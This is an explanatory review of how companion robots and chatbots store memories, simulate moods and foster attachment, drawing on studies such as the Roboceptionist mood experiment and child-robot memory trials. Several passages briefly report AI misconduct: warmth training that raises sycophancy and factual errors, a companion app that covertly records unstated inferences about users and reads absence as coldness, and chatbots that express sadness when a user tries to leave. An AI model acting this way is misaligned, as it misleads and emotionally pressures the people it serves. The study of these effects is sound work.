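# Memory, Simulated Mood and Attachment in Companion Robots and Chatbots

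## How companions remember people and display moods

A companion is a robot or chatbot that someone builds or uses for a continuing personal relationship, and not only for tasks. Recent laws define the word for their own purposes. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT released ELIZA, a simple therapy program that mirrored what users typed, in the 1960s and was startled by his students' attachment to it. Companions now include home robots and language-model companions, which are chatbots whose replies come from a large language model. Some language-model companions are dedicated products such as Replika and Character.AI, and others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to which a user has given a persona and a history. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson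 and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems.

Persistent memory and simulated mood separate a companion from a program that merely chats. Persistent memory is information about a user that the system keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones. A memory reference is a remark that shows the user the companion has kept something. Simulated mood is a lasting emotional tone that the system displays, such as cheerful or sad, while a displayed emotion is a momentary reaction in words, voice or face. Neither term implies that the machine feels anything. For example, a robot that sounds flat all morning has a simulated mood, and if it laughs at a joke during that time, the laugh is a displayed emotion.

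### From a chat to a stored fact and back

A language model on its own has no persistent state, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains. It computes each reply from its context, which is the text the software gives it. Anything from last week affects the reply only if it is in that text, so developers build a memory system around the model.

Suppose that on Monday 2 March a user named Anna tells her companion that her dog Biscuit has been vomiting since last night and that she is taking him to the vet tomorrow. She talks to it again on Thursday.

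In the first step, extraction, a language model reads Monday's conversation with instructions about what to keep. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reprints one set of instructions, written for a memory system called Mem0: each memory should make sense by itself, name the person, include emotional states and give specific dates. A good record of Monday would be "Anna's dog Biscuit has been vomiting since Sunday 1 March; vet appointment Tuesday 3 March; Anna is worried." The useful change here is replacing "tomorrow" with a date.

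Developers disagree about what a system may record about a user. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects for *A Life of Its Own*. They found that GAIA, an assistant, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence, while Miru, a companion app, also stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue. A system like Miru might record that a user is anxious even though she never said so, and its later replies would not reveal that it had done this.

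The system next stores the new record, which it has to reconcile with the old ones. In *Cognis* (2026), the software fetches the ten most similar existing memories and shows them to the language model with the new message. The model then marks any old record that the message supersedes for updating or deletion. If Anna writes on Wednesday that Biscuit is eating again, "vomiting" should disappear at this step.

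On Thursday Anna types "I'm back. What a week." The store may hold hundreds of records, and retrieval picks a few. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, give the ranking formula of their own system, which the company ZifaCorp develops:

score = 0.35 × similarity to the new message + 0.30 × memory strength + 0.35 × importance

A record's strength depends on its age, how often the system has used it, its importance and the emotion attached to it. In an invented example, the Biscuit record has values of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 and scores 0.595, while a record that Anna likes detective novels has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 and scores 0.29. The Biscuit record ranks higher even though Anna's message does not mention a dog.

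The last step is insertion. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes the usual input as a sequence of text containing the system instructions, the stored facts and the user's message, in that order. The model generates its reply from the whole sequence. Some research systems insert something other than text. *Memorilla* (2026), for example, turns stored conversations into numerical vectors and feeds those to the model, which stays unchanged.

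If every step works, the companion recalls correctly and asks how Biscuit got on at the vet on Tuesday. If the extractor copied the word "tomorrow" without a date, the recall is stale and the companion says "Good luck at the vet tomorrow!" After Anna's good news on Wednesday, it would also be stale to ask whether Biscuit is still vomiting, which happens if the system added the new record but left the old one in place. In a missed recall, the companion asks Anna whether she has any pets. This fault may date back to Monday. The system of Fang and colleagues moves a session summary into long-term episodic memory only if its importance reaches 0.5 or the session had an emotional peak, so a flat remark that the dog is "a bit off" might never reach that layer.

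In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), twelve of nineteen people who used a companion reported that it had forgotten earlier context. One said it kept treating an event from three days before as current, even after a correction. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which new evidence makes an old belief about the user false. They found that models often accept the outdated belief when the user's question assumes it.

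Memory in commercial systems has improved. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote notes during a chat, mostly when the user gave a strong cue. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 replacement, a background process that rereads many conversations and updates the notes as time passes. For example, once July is over, it rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" to put the trip in the past. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, accuracy on time-sensitive items in OpenAI's tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%.

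Even when a companion remembers a fact accurately, it may not be right to bring it up. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight companion users about times when a companion remembered or forgot something. One was pleased when her companion asked whether the batch of jasmine she had made last time had dried. But another time, she was happily singing karaoke when it asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Memory can also shape a reply implicitly. Another user valued a role-play character who repeated a familiar gesture without mentioning the earlier occasion.

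Scripted robots use a much simpler method, in which programmers write a sentence with gaps, such as "Last time you told me that [pet] was [condition]. Is [pet] better now?", and the software fills the gaps with stored answers. The robot can say only what someone wrote in advance. It cannot connect a remark about a hard week with a sick dog, and if the speech recogniser mishears an answer, the robot will repeat the mistake. However, it will not make up details, as a language model can. One user whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had to correct a romantic backstory that the model had invented for a character. This difference affects how far results from one kind of companion apply to the other, because an experimenter using a scripted robot knows exactly which memory references each participant heard, whereas a language-model companion produces different ones for everybody, some of them wrong.

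### Why the facts and the manner can part company

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually hold nothing about a particular user such as Anna. One model serves many users, and retraining it after each conversation would be slow and costly. According to Cheong, memory in most deployed systems is kept largely outside these weights, and the software selects and reintroduces it when the model runs.

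An operator, the business that provides the companion, can therefore change one part and keep the other. If it replaces the model on Wednesday night, the companion still has the record about Biscuit on Thursday, but it may ask about the dog more briskly and with fewer jokes. If it deletes the store and keeps the model, Anna gets the familiar voice, but the companion has no record of her dog. Fang and colleagues showed that the two parts are separable by pairing the same memory system with four different language models. Compared with the raw chat history, the memory system raised emotional intelligence ratings by 0.64 points on a five-point scale with Claude and by 0.27 with GLM-5.2, where the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

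Deleting a companion's memories can also change its manner, because the stored memories may include a nickname, a running joke or a note on how the user likes to be comforted. Deletion does not always erase a memory, however. According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Feng and colleagues found that Leon, an open-source assistant, marks a record as deleted and permanently removes it only after a retention period. Ombre Brain, a memory component, uses a formula to make memories fade and moves the faded ones to an archive. Emotionally intense memories fade more slowly, so an episode that a user would rather forget may outlast a detail she wanted kept.

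### How a system produces a mood

One method is to store the mood as numbers. The Roboceptionist, a robot receptionist from the 2000s, had a broadly similar stored mood. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, Auri, a chat companion tested for 21 days with 96 people aged 18 to 26. Auri keeps three values: energy (from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5), valence, or how positive the mood is (from −1 to 1, starting at 0), and arousal, or how excited it is (from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5). Events and the user's reactions change these values. The software translates them into a label such as "tired" and adds it to the language model's input beside the memories, and the model then writes as a tired character would. Low energy also steers Auri's invented daily life towards activities that meet physical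 needs.

Fang and colleagues gave their companion a mood that behaves like a weight on a damped spring:

*m* **e**″ = Σ **f** − *k*(**e** − **e**₀) − *c* **e**′

Here **e** is the current mood on three scales, **e**₀ is the resting mood for the companion's personality, and each **f** is a push from something the user has said. The constant *k* sets how strongly the mood returns to rest, *c* damps the movement, and *m* makes the mood slower to respond. News of Biscuit's illness would push the mood down, and it would drift back over the following exchanges.

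It is doubtful that a mood component improves replies. Adding one brought no measurable gain on any of five measures when structured memory was present, and it helped some models and hurt others when structured memory was absent. A language model scored the quality of single replies, so the result doesn't show how a companion with moods affects a person over months. Qin and colleagues did ask people about Auri and reported gains in perceived naturalness, coherence and emotional harmony, but Auri combined mood with memory and an invented daily life, so the gains are hard to attribute to mood alone.

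A stored mood can also change between conversations. Feng and colleagues found that Miru has variables for the app's own mood and the user's estimated mood, both of which shift as the user's absence grows. They also found an instruction to treat a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. A user like Anna, away from Monday to Thursday, could return to a different tone even though nothing in the conversation had caused the change.

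A persona instruction is simpler. The developer or user writes a few lines, such as "You are cheerful and a little shy", and the software places them at the top of every input. Because there is no variable to update, the tone stays the same until somebody edits the text or the model drifts from it during the conversation.

Developers can also train the tone into a model's weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe a character in about ten first-person statements. One model answers a set of prompts as that character, and the researchers train another to prefer those answers to its own. They then train it further on self-descriptions and on conversations with itself. Characters made this way held up better against adversarial prompts than characters set by persona instructions.

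Training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the question included an expression of sadness. Three of the same models showed no consistent loss of accuracy when trained on a cold style instead, so the warmth itself is the likely cause. Someone who asks a companion for medical advice while upset is close to the case where the error rate rose most.

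When a companion's model is replaced, a tone trained into the old model's weights is lost. A persona instruction or a stored mood value remains, although the new model may express "cheerful" or "tired" differently.

### Trust, attachment, dependence and grief

Trust is a willingness to rely on what a companion says, or to confide in it, even though it could let you down. Researchers measure it with rating scales or by observing behaviour, such as whether people follow advice or share something private. People can trust a companion without feeling close to it. In a four-week randomised trial, Kirk and colleagues had people talk with AI models that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendly. Participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, while the trial's other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50.

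Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular other and is distressed by separation. The concept comes from John Bowlby's and Mary Ainsworth's work on infants and their caregivers. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists the four markers that psychologists look for:

- Proximity maintenance: the person keeps the other close, physically or in mind.
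- Separation distress: absence or loss brings sadness and longing.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the other for comfort when upset.
- Secure base: the bond gives the person the confidence to go off and do other things.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, apply a stricter standard. They follow Ainsworth, for whom a bond can be lasting, specific, emotionally important and painful to break without being an attachment. The other party must also serve as a source of security, and Khan and Blagrove look for this in behaviour under stress. They agree with an earlier review that no current human–robot relationship has met the standard. Much of the disagreement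 is over what counts as proof, since De Freitas relies heavily on interviews and ratings. A cautious reader would assess each marker separately, so that recorded sadness at parting is evidence of separation distress but leaves the other three markers open.

Most instruments are questionnaires. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users and then tested a scale on 673 people in China. The scale's 20 items fall into four groups: emotional realism (the sense that the AI's care is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Kirk and colleagues used a narrower measure, asking participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended.

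Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other relationships or activities. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) uses a questionnaire about whether people spend more time with the companion than they intended, feel an urge to use it more and more, and would become restless or irritable if forbidden to use it. These items concern loss of control, so someone who has a long chat every day but could easily skip it would score low on them.

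Grief is distress over a loss, with a longing to have the lost one back, and researchers have to separate it from a customer's annoyance. De Freitas describes a study in which he and his colleagues asked Replika users to rate separately how much disappointment and how much mourning they would feel if they lost the companion or other things. Users did not expect noticeably more disappointment over the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology and less only than a beloved pet. They may have misjudged how they would feel.

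Liking a companion, or using it every day, does not establish attachment. Khan and Blagrove point to an early study in which infants did not reliably attach to the person who did most of their routine care. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking and attachment moved in opposite directions. Participants initially rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, sadness at parting rose, more steeply for the warm models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

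Part of that shrinking lead may be a novelty effect, in which early interest in a new device fades with repeated use. People may enjoy a robot for twenty minutes but find it boring within two weeks, and an experiment that ends on the first day would miss that change. Cold models in the trial gained about 0.19 points a session while warm ones lost 0.17, so a comparison on day one would have overstated the long-run appeal of warmth.

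## A robot receptionist with changing moods

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh varied the Roboceptionist's mood and recorded how visitors reacted. The university installed the robot near the entrance of its Robotics Institute in November 2003 and gave it the character of a young woman named Valerie. *Believable Robot Characters* (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, 2011) describes the robot as a monitor with a cartoonish face, on a mount that turned towards people when a laser sensor detected them. Visitors typed and the robot answered aloud. It could find someone's office, give directions and report the weather, but it failed to understand about a quarter of what people typed.

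Reid Simmons, the computer scientist who created the robot, did not expect usefulness alone to hold people's interest. In NPR's *Robot Receptionist Dishes Directions and Attitude* (2005), he pointed out that the longest-running television shows are soap operas, whose characters and stories keep changing. Staff and students from the School of Drama therefore wrote an ongoing story for the robot, usually a year of dialogue at a time, with three or four storylines that each built to a climax. Valerie had trouble with her mother and her boyfriends and wanted to be a lounge singer. Visitors could overhear her phone calls or ask about her psychiatrist, according to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Meet Valerie, Carnegie Mellon's First Storytelling Roboceptionist*. The software stored each fact with the dates when it was true, so the answer to "Who is your boyfriend?" could change from one day to the next.

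The robot also had a small persistent memory. If a visitor swiped a university identity card, the robot could wish them a happy birthday and avoid repeating stories they had already heard. It treated anyone who did not swipe as a stranger.

*Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (2005) covers nine months of use. Many visitors kept coming back daily, but few exchanges lasted more than 30 seconds. The daily visits suggest that interest outlasted the novelty effect, though people who worked in the building passed the booth anyway, so visiting took almost no effort.

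Some visitors were interested in the character, while others only wanted practical information. Simmons and colleagues classified 197 exchanges from five days in March 2008, after a character called Tank had replaced Valerie. Visitors asked for directions, the weather or the time in about 43% of the exchanges, and 31% were about the robot itself. Only 6.6% included both.

### The mood experiment

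Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2006), in *Interactions with a Moody Robot*, tested whether a simulated mood changes how long people talk to a robot. For nine weeks, Valerie displayed one mood each day:

- **Happy:** the robot gave a wide smile and a nod, or bounced its head from side to side.
- **Neutral:** it gave a smaller smile and a nod, or glanced away briefly.
- **Sad:** it looked away from the visitor or seemed to sigh.

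The differences were small, and even the neutral robot sometimes smiled. The researchers matched each day's mood to the storyline so that the robot would not look happy when its character was having a bad week.

The main measure was the number of messages a visitor typed in one conversation. Simmons and colleagues report the averages separately for weeks with few visitors and weeks with many:

| Mood displayed | Quiet weeks | Busy weeks |
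|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.19 | 3.33 |
| Happy | 3.49 | 3.92 |
| Sad | 3.74 | 3.79 |

People typed about half a message more to a happy or sad robot than to a neutral one in busy weeks, and about half a message less in quiet weeks. Both differences were at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 in busy weeks and 0.03 in quiet ones). The number of messages did not differ significantly between the happy and sad robots in either kind of week.

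Overall, the moods made almost no difference to the number of messages. Judging by the published statistics, there were about 1,240 conversations in quiet weeks and 1,420 in busy ones. If each mood had an equal share of them, the overall averages were about 3.7 messages for neutral, 3.7 for happy and 3.8 for sad. The finding therefore appears only when busy and quiet weeks are analysed separately.

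The p-values probably also overstate the evidence. The researchers assigned moods by day, so nine five-day weeks provided only 45 days, or about 15 for each mood. Conversations on the same day shared a storyline, weather and campus events, any of which could have affected their length, but the sample sizes in the tests suggest that the analysis treated every conversation as independent. Another difficulty is that the moods matched the storyline, so the character may have had more or less to talk about on sad days.

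### Why the effect might have reversed

Simmons and colleagues tentatively suggest that familiarity explains the reversal. Busy weeks probably brought more first-time visitors, who may have found a moody robot more interesting than a neutral one. In quiet weeks, more visitors were regulars, who may have felt they had more in common with a robot that showed a mood, and so needed fewer words to get what they wanted.

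The first half of this explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the sad robot well. Conversations with the sad robot were almost the same length in both kinds of week, at 3.74 and 3.79 messages. The largest change was in conversations with the neutral robot, which were 0.86 messages shorter in busy weeks. A complete explanation has to account for why newcomers lost interest in a neutral face so quickly, or why regulars talked to it for so long.

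The second half is weaker because it interprets conversation length in two ways, treating longer conversations as interest among new visitors and shorter ones as efficiency among regulars. Regulars might equally have cut the conversation short because they found the sighing and head-bouncing tiresome. If efficiency were the reason, regulars should have got answers to as many questions in fewer messages, which could have been checked in the conversation logs. The identity cards could also have been used to separate returning visitors from new ones, at least among those who swiped. The number of visitors in a week is only a rough substitute because, for example, people in a busy lobby may have been showing the robot to friends or hurrying because someone was waiting.

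Sympathy is not a good explanation either. If people had stayed to comfort a sad robot, sadness should have lengthened conversations more than happiness did. In busy weeks it did not, though the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a small difference. Valerie's sadness also came from a story and was visible to everyone who passed, whereas some chatbots express sadness when a particular user tries to leave.

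### A model with three layers

Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2006), in *Modeling Affect in Socially Interactive Robots*, set out a fuller model of the robot's emotional displays, which they implemented on the Roboceptionist. It has three layers that change at different speeds:

- **Emotion** can be joy, sadness, frustration or anger, and lasts only as long as the line of dialogue that goes with it.
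- **Mood** is positive or negative, with a certain strength, and comes mainly from events in the character's life.
- **Attitude** is a lasting disposition towards one visitor, which builds up from the emotions that arose in earlier encounters with that person.

Simmons and colleagues explain how the first two layers work. Each event in the story contributes to the mood. The contribution grows exponentially as the event approaches, peaks when it happens and then fades exponentially. One way to write this is:

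mood at time *t* = Σ *a* × 2^(−|*t* − *t*₀| / *h*)

Here *t*₀ is the time of an event, *a* is its peak effect, and *h* is the time the effect takes to halve. The sum covers all events in the story.

Suppose Valerie has an audition at noon on Wednesday that goes badly, and the event has a peak of −0.8 and a halving time of one day. Her mood is −0.2 at noon on Monday, −0.4 on Tuesday and −0.8 on Wednesday. It returns to −0.4 on Thursday and −0.2 on Friday. The robot looks gloomy both before and after the audition, as a nervous singer might.

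On Thursday at noon, a student named Ben swipes his card and types "I love you." The robot is scripted to look happy and reply that Ben doesn't even know it. Its mood strengthens emotions of the same kind and weakens opposite ones in proportion to the mood's intensity. If the happiness normally has a strength of 0.5 and the robot is in a bad mood of intensity 0.4, a simple version of the rule gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so Ben sees a faint smile. In an equally strong good mood, the happiness would have a strength of 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.7, and he would see a bigger smile.

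Then another student, Carl, swipes his card and swears at the robot. Anger matches the robot's bad mood, so the same rule raises the anger from 0.5 to 0.7. The insult also lowers the mood, perhaps from −0.4 to −0.5. If nothing else happens, the mood drifts back to the level set by the story.

Ben's kindness does not have the opposite effect, because in this model friendly exchanges only strengthen a mood that is already positive, while unfriendly ones lower any mood. Simmons told NPR that it would be interesting to see whether people tried to cheer Tank up. Under this rule, a visitor who tried would get a brief smile but would not improve Tank's underlying mood.

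By the following week, the audition has almost stopped affecting the robot's mood, but the attitudes remain. The robot now has a slightly favourable attitude to Ben and an unfavourable one to Carl, so it can treat them differently even when its mood is the same for both. Attitudes need persistent memory because the robot has to know who is in front of it. NPR reported that in late 2005 Tank could detect a person but could not tell whether it had met them before. Without a card or some other means of identification, the model cannot link an attitude to a person.

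### Whether people recognised the displays

*Affective Social Robots* (Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons, 2010) reported two studies of the model. In a web-based study, people looked at the robot's facial expressions and said which emotion they saw. *Robot Emotions*, a set of lecture slides that summarises the work, reports that more than 100 people took part and that they identified the basic emotions accurately. These participants were asked to read the robot's face, whereas a visitor looking for an office might not notice the expressions.

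The other study ran in the lobby for nine weeks and used positive, negative and neutral moods. It appears to be the 2006 experiment with survey results added, although the slides list just over 1,600 interactions and the statistics published in 2011 imply about 2,660. According to the slides, 120 surveys showed that people could tell the moods apart and found the positive robot more natural and easier to understand. The slides conclude that the effect of mood on the interaction was hard to pinpoint.

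In surveys, people rated the happy robot better, but in quiet weeks they had shorter conversations with it than with the neutral one. A designer who judged Valerie's moods by ratings alone would have chosen the happy mood every day.

The facial-expression study tested emotions, and the lobby study tested a mood that was the same for every visitor on a given day. Neither study varied the robot's attitude to individual visitors, the layer that most resembles a companion's relationship with one user.

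### From interest to attachment

The number of messages typed in a lobby measures engagement, not trust or attachment. The researchers could have examined trust by checking whether visitors followed the robot's directions, especially after it had made a mistake. Measuring attachment would require following the same people over time. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues) reviews 120 studies and counts a study as long-term only if the same users met the robot in more than three sessions. The mood experiment lasted nine weeks, but it compared conversations and did not follow each person from one visit to the next.

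Simmons and colleagues avoided interviews because they wanted people to behave as they would with nobody watching. The logs contain insults and marriage proposals that visitors might have held back in a laboratory. Without interviews, however, the researchers usually did not know who the visitors were or what they thought of the robot.

The evidence for attachment is anecdotal. Simmons and colleagues write that many people came back to follow the stories and that some became quite emotionally attached. The closest thing to a test came in October 2005, when Tank replaced Valerie. Simmons told NPR that people most often asked "Where's Valerie?", followed by "Bring her back."

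The university had kept the hardware and most of the software but changed the face, the voice and the life story, so these were what people missed. Nobody measured how sad they were or how long the feeling lasted, and Simmons gave no count of how many had asked. Some may have been grieving, while others may have felt like viewers whose favourite show had been cancelled.

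## Experiments with robots that remembered people

Kirby and colleagues designed the Roboceptionist to form an attitude towards each visitor, which required it to remember earlier meetings, but they never tested that part of their model. Other researchers have tested memory directly by comparing people who use a robot that refers to what it remembers with people who use one that covers the same topics without those references. Most of these robots follow a script.

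It is difficult to change a robot's memory without changing its other behavior. A robot asks fewer questions if it has already stored where a child has been. A robot that uses somebody's name may seem friendlier even if it has stored nothing else. When two versions of a robot differ in several such ways, the experiment measures the combined effect of those differences rather than the effect of memory alone.

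### Four conversations in an hour

In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (2017), Leite, Pereira and Lehman studied 67 children aged 4 to 10. Each child spent about an hour moving between three activities: making up a superhero story, playing a video game with another robot, and helping on-screen characters solve problems. Along the way, the child stopped four times to talk to PIPER, a robot in the corridor. A hidden operator listened and chose the menu option closest to what the child had said, and software then produced PIPER's reply.

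The researchers divided the children into three groups:

- **Control:** PIPER talked as if it had never met the child. After each activity it had to ask, "What activity did you just do?"
- **Memory:** PIPER greeted the child with "you're back!" and asked whether the activity had been fun, because the child had already told it where they were going.
- **Memory and opinions:** PIPER did the same but also volunteered opinions that agreed with the child's. For example, it praised the video game to children who had rated it highly and told the others how hard it was. It had this information from ratings that the children had filled in out of its sight.

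In the last conversation, PIPER asked children in the control and memory groups which activity they had liked best. It guessed the favorites of children in the remaining group, with lines such as "I bet it was storytelling!"

Two coders watched the videos for signs of pleasure just after PIPER spoke a line that differed between groups. On average, children showed pleasure in 48% of these moments in the second conversation, 31% in the third and 24% in the fourth, so the novelty effect was visible within an hour. The decline was steepest in the control group among children aged 7 to 10, while among those aged 4 to 6 it was steepest in the two groups with memory, until PIPER's guess in the last conversation.

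The guess seems to have pleased children of all ages. Those who heard it showed pleasure in 36% of the moments in that conversation, compared with 16% in the memory group and 21% in the control group. Only the difference between 36% and 16% was statistically significant. The memory group did no better than the control group, so a few signs of familiarity had little effect overall. Children responded to a remark that combined several facts to draw a conclusion about them. Leite and colleagues suspect that the memory group would have reacted as well if PIPER's script had included a guess, but they did not test this.

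Children also rated how much they liked PIPER on a scale of five smiley faces, after the first conversation and again after the last:

| Group | Ages 4–6, first | Ages 4–6, last | Ages 7–10, first | Ages 7–10, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.54 | 4.62 |
| Memory | 4.39 | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.58 |
| Memory and opinions | 4.82 | 4.64 | 3.91 | 4.46 |

Younger children's liking rose only in the control group, while older children's rose most with memory and opinions. Leite and colleagues take this as further evidence that older children respond better to memory and younger ones to its absence. However, the first conversation was the same for everyone apart from the goodbye, so differences in the first ratings were probably due to chance. In each age band, the group that gained most had started lowest, so the gains may be little more than low first ratings returning to normal.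 By the end, older children liked the control version slightly more than the version with memory and opinions.

Each child also gave a sticker to whichever of three robots seemed smartest. PIPER won 9 of 22 votes in the control group, 13 of 22 in the memory group and 16 of 22 in the group with memory and opinions. Leite and colleagues report a chi-square of 5.24 and a p-value below 0.05, but with two degrees of freedom, that chi-square gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-values printed for the other three stickers are also half what they should be. The vote counts give an even weaker result, with a chi-square of 4.59 and a p-value of 0.10. Memory may have made PIPER seem smarter, but the experiment was too small to show that it did, with only about eleven children of each age band in each group.

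### Five sessions over two months

An hour is too short to find out whether memory keeps children interested once the novelty has gone. For *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) took a small humanoid robot called Hero to a Dutch school. There, 46 children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, each talked to it alone in five sessions of about fifteen minutes over two months. Every child heard the same continuing story, in which Hero trained for the Robot Olympics and won a silver medal. The robot ran without an operator. It understood the child's spoken answer to 82% of its questions, and children could usually answer the rest by pressing a button on its foot.

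From the second session on, about half the children heard lines that used their earlier answers. The others heard lines of equal length that did not. The words in square brackets came from the child:

| Purpose of the line | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hi [name], nice to see you" | "Hi, nice to see you" |
| Personal remark | "I know you like [sheep]" | "I learned about dogs" |
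| Return to an old topic | "Last time you mentioned [ice cream]" | "I saw someone eat pizza" |
| Start of a new topic | "Let's talk about your favorite sport, [taekwondo]" | "Let's talk about a cool sport, football" |
| Look ahead | "Let's talk about [risotto] next time" | "I hope to make pizza someday" |

Children in the memory group also invented a secret handshake with Hero, set to a song from TikTok, and the robot performed it at every greeting and goodbye. With the control group, it only waved. For the memory group, the software also chose some topics to match the children's interests, and their decisions in the story carried over from one session to the next.

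Memory slowed a decline in how close the children felt to Hero, but did not make them feel closer over time. On a five-point scale of friendship with the robot, the two groups gave similar ratings after the first and third sessions. Ratings then fell in both groups, but less in the memory group, which ended at 3.95, against 3.41 for the control group. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children first rated the friendship they hoped for and later the one they had. The children may also have come to like the robot less, and it is impossible to tell from a rating scale which explanation is right.

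The children's willingness to keep talking to Hero followed a similar pattern. The memory group's median stayed near the top of the scale, while the control group's fell from 4.6 after the first session to 4.3 after the fifth. The groups differed significantly only after the fifth session, when the memory group's median was 4.8. This result is weaker than the one for closeness, because the overall test of whether the groups changed differently over time was not significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers compared the last two sessions after seeing the scores diverge.

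Two children in the control group left after the third session, saying they would rather focus on schoolwork. The analysis covers the children who finished, 24 whose robot had memory and 20 whose robot did not. If the two who left were losing interest in the robot, excluding them makes the control robot look more appealing than it was.

Children did not confide more in the robot that remembered them, but the measure was narrow. Ligthart and colleagues counted the words in children's answers to questions such as why chilli was their favourite pizza topping, and most children gave a short factual reason. Even a child who felt close to the robot would have had little reason to say more.

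Smiles are the best evidence that children enjoyed the memory references themselves. On average, 36% of children smiled when Hero mentioned something personal about them, and 6% smiled at the generic replacement. For the handshake, the figures were 44% and 14%, but a robot dancing to a pop song is more amusing than one waving, even to a child who doesn't care about being remembered. A single coder scored all the reactions. The memory group had also reacted somewhat more positively in the first session, before the references began, but that difference was not significant.

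### A mathematics tutor returns after nine months

Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues (2024), in *Back to School*, tested whether a robot's memory helps after a break in use, such as a school holiday or a months-long repair. Their robot taught mathematics through stories about its imaginary past jobs, each containing a multiplication problem. As a dishwasher, for example, it had to clean 7 stacks of 14 plates. Children had three sessions in one week and a fourth nine months later. Of the original 130 children, 113 completed the study.

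At the reunion, the robot in the memory group said each child's name, showed their secret handshake and recalled five of their interests or preferences. The control robot waved, said "Hi, nice to see you again" and explained why it liked mathematics. Afterwards the children rated how strongly they felt that the robot remembered them, on a four-point scale. The median was 4 in the memory group and 3 in the control group.

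A median of 3 meant "a little", which is surprising because these children's robot had recalled nothing. The researchers analysed interviews with 55 of the children. In the control group, 19% wrongly believed that the robot had recalled their interests, name or handshake, and another 38% felt remembered but could not explain why. Some felt remembered just because the robot said "nice to see you again". Children can feel remembered by a machine that has kept nothing about them, which matters for any rule that relies on users to notice what a companion stores.

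After the first week, children in the control group were fairly sure that the robot was referring to things they had told it, although all its lines were generic. After the fourth session, they reported fewer such references, while children in the memory group reported about as many as before.

Ligthart and colleagues combined six questions about comfort, similarity, friendship and wanting more contact into a relationship score. The two groups' scores did not differ before the break. Afterwards, the median was 3.8 with memory and 3.6 without, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). As with Hero, both groups' scores had fallen, and the control group's had fallen further. But the difference between the two declines was not significant (p = 0.19), so the study only modestly supports the idea that memory protects a relationship over a long gap.

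Feeling remembered was weakly related to the relationship score, with a correlation of 0.19. The link came from children who thought that the robot suited them or felt like a friend. Feeling remembered had little or no relation to wanting to chat longer, do more activities or meet more often, with correlations of 0.07 or less. Feeling remembered may make children like the robot more, but children who already think of it as a friend may also be quicker to feel remembered by it.

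Matching the mathematics stories to children's interests was less successful. A child who had mentioned pizza might hear that the robot used to make a lot of it in a restaurant. After the first week, children whose robot had memory rated these stories more interesting than control children rated the generic ones (medians of 4 and 3). After the break, both medians were 3.

About 60% of the stories in the fourth session used information that was nine months old, and some of it was probably out of date. Ligthart and colleagues also point out that some preferences may never have been real. A child asked for a favourite wild animal will usually name one, whether or not they care about it, and may not recognise the answer months later. They propose that a robot should check old facts with the child after a long break. One child in the control group saw being forgotten as a chance to tell the robot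 something more current.

### Snack deliveries to adults

*Personalization in HRI* (Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of a robot's memory with adults in an office building at Carnegie Mellon. The robot, Snackbot, was about 1.4 metres tall and rolled from office to office delivering free snacks that people had ordered on a website. The trial ran for four months in 2011, and each of the 21 participants used the service for about two months. A hidden operator chose Snackbot's lines from a script.

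On the first few visits, usually four, the robot made small talk with everyone about the weather or baseball. After that, it added remarks based on its records for nine people and continued with small talk alone for twelve. The records covered which snacks a person ordered, whether they had been in when the robot came, and how often it had broken down in front of them, for which it apologised. They did not include anything people had said.

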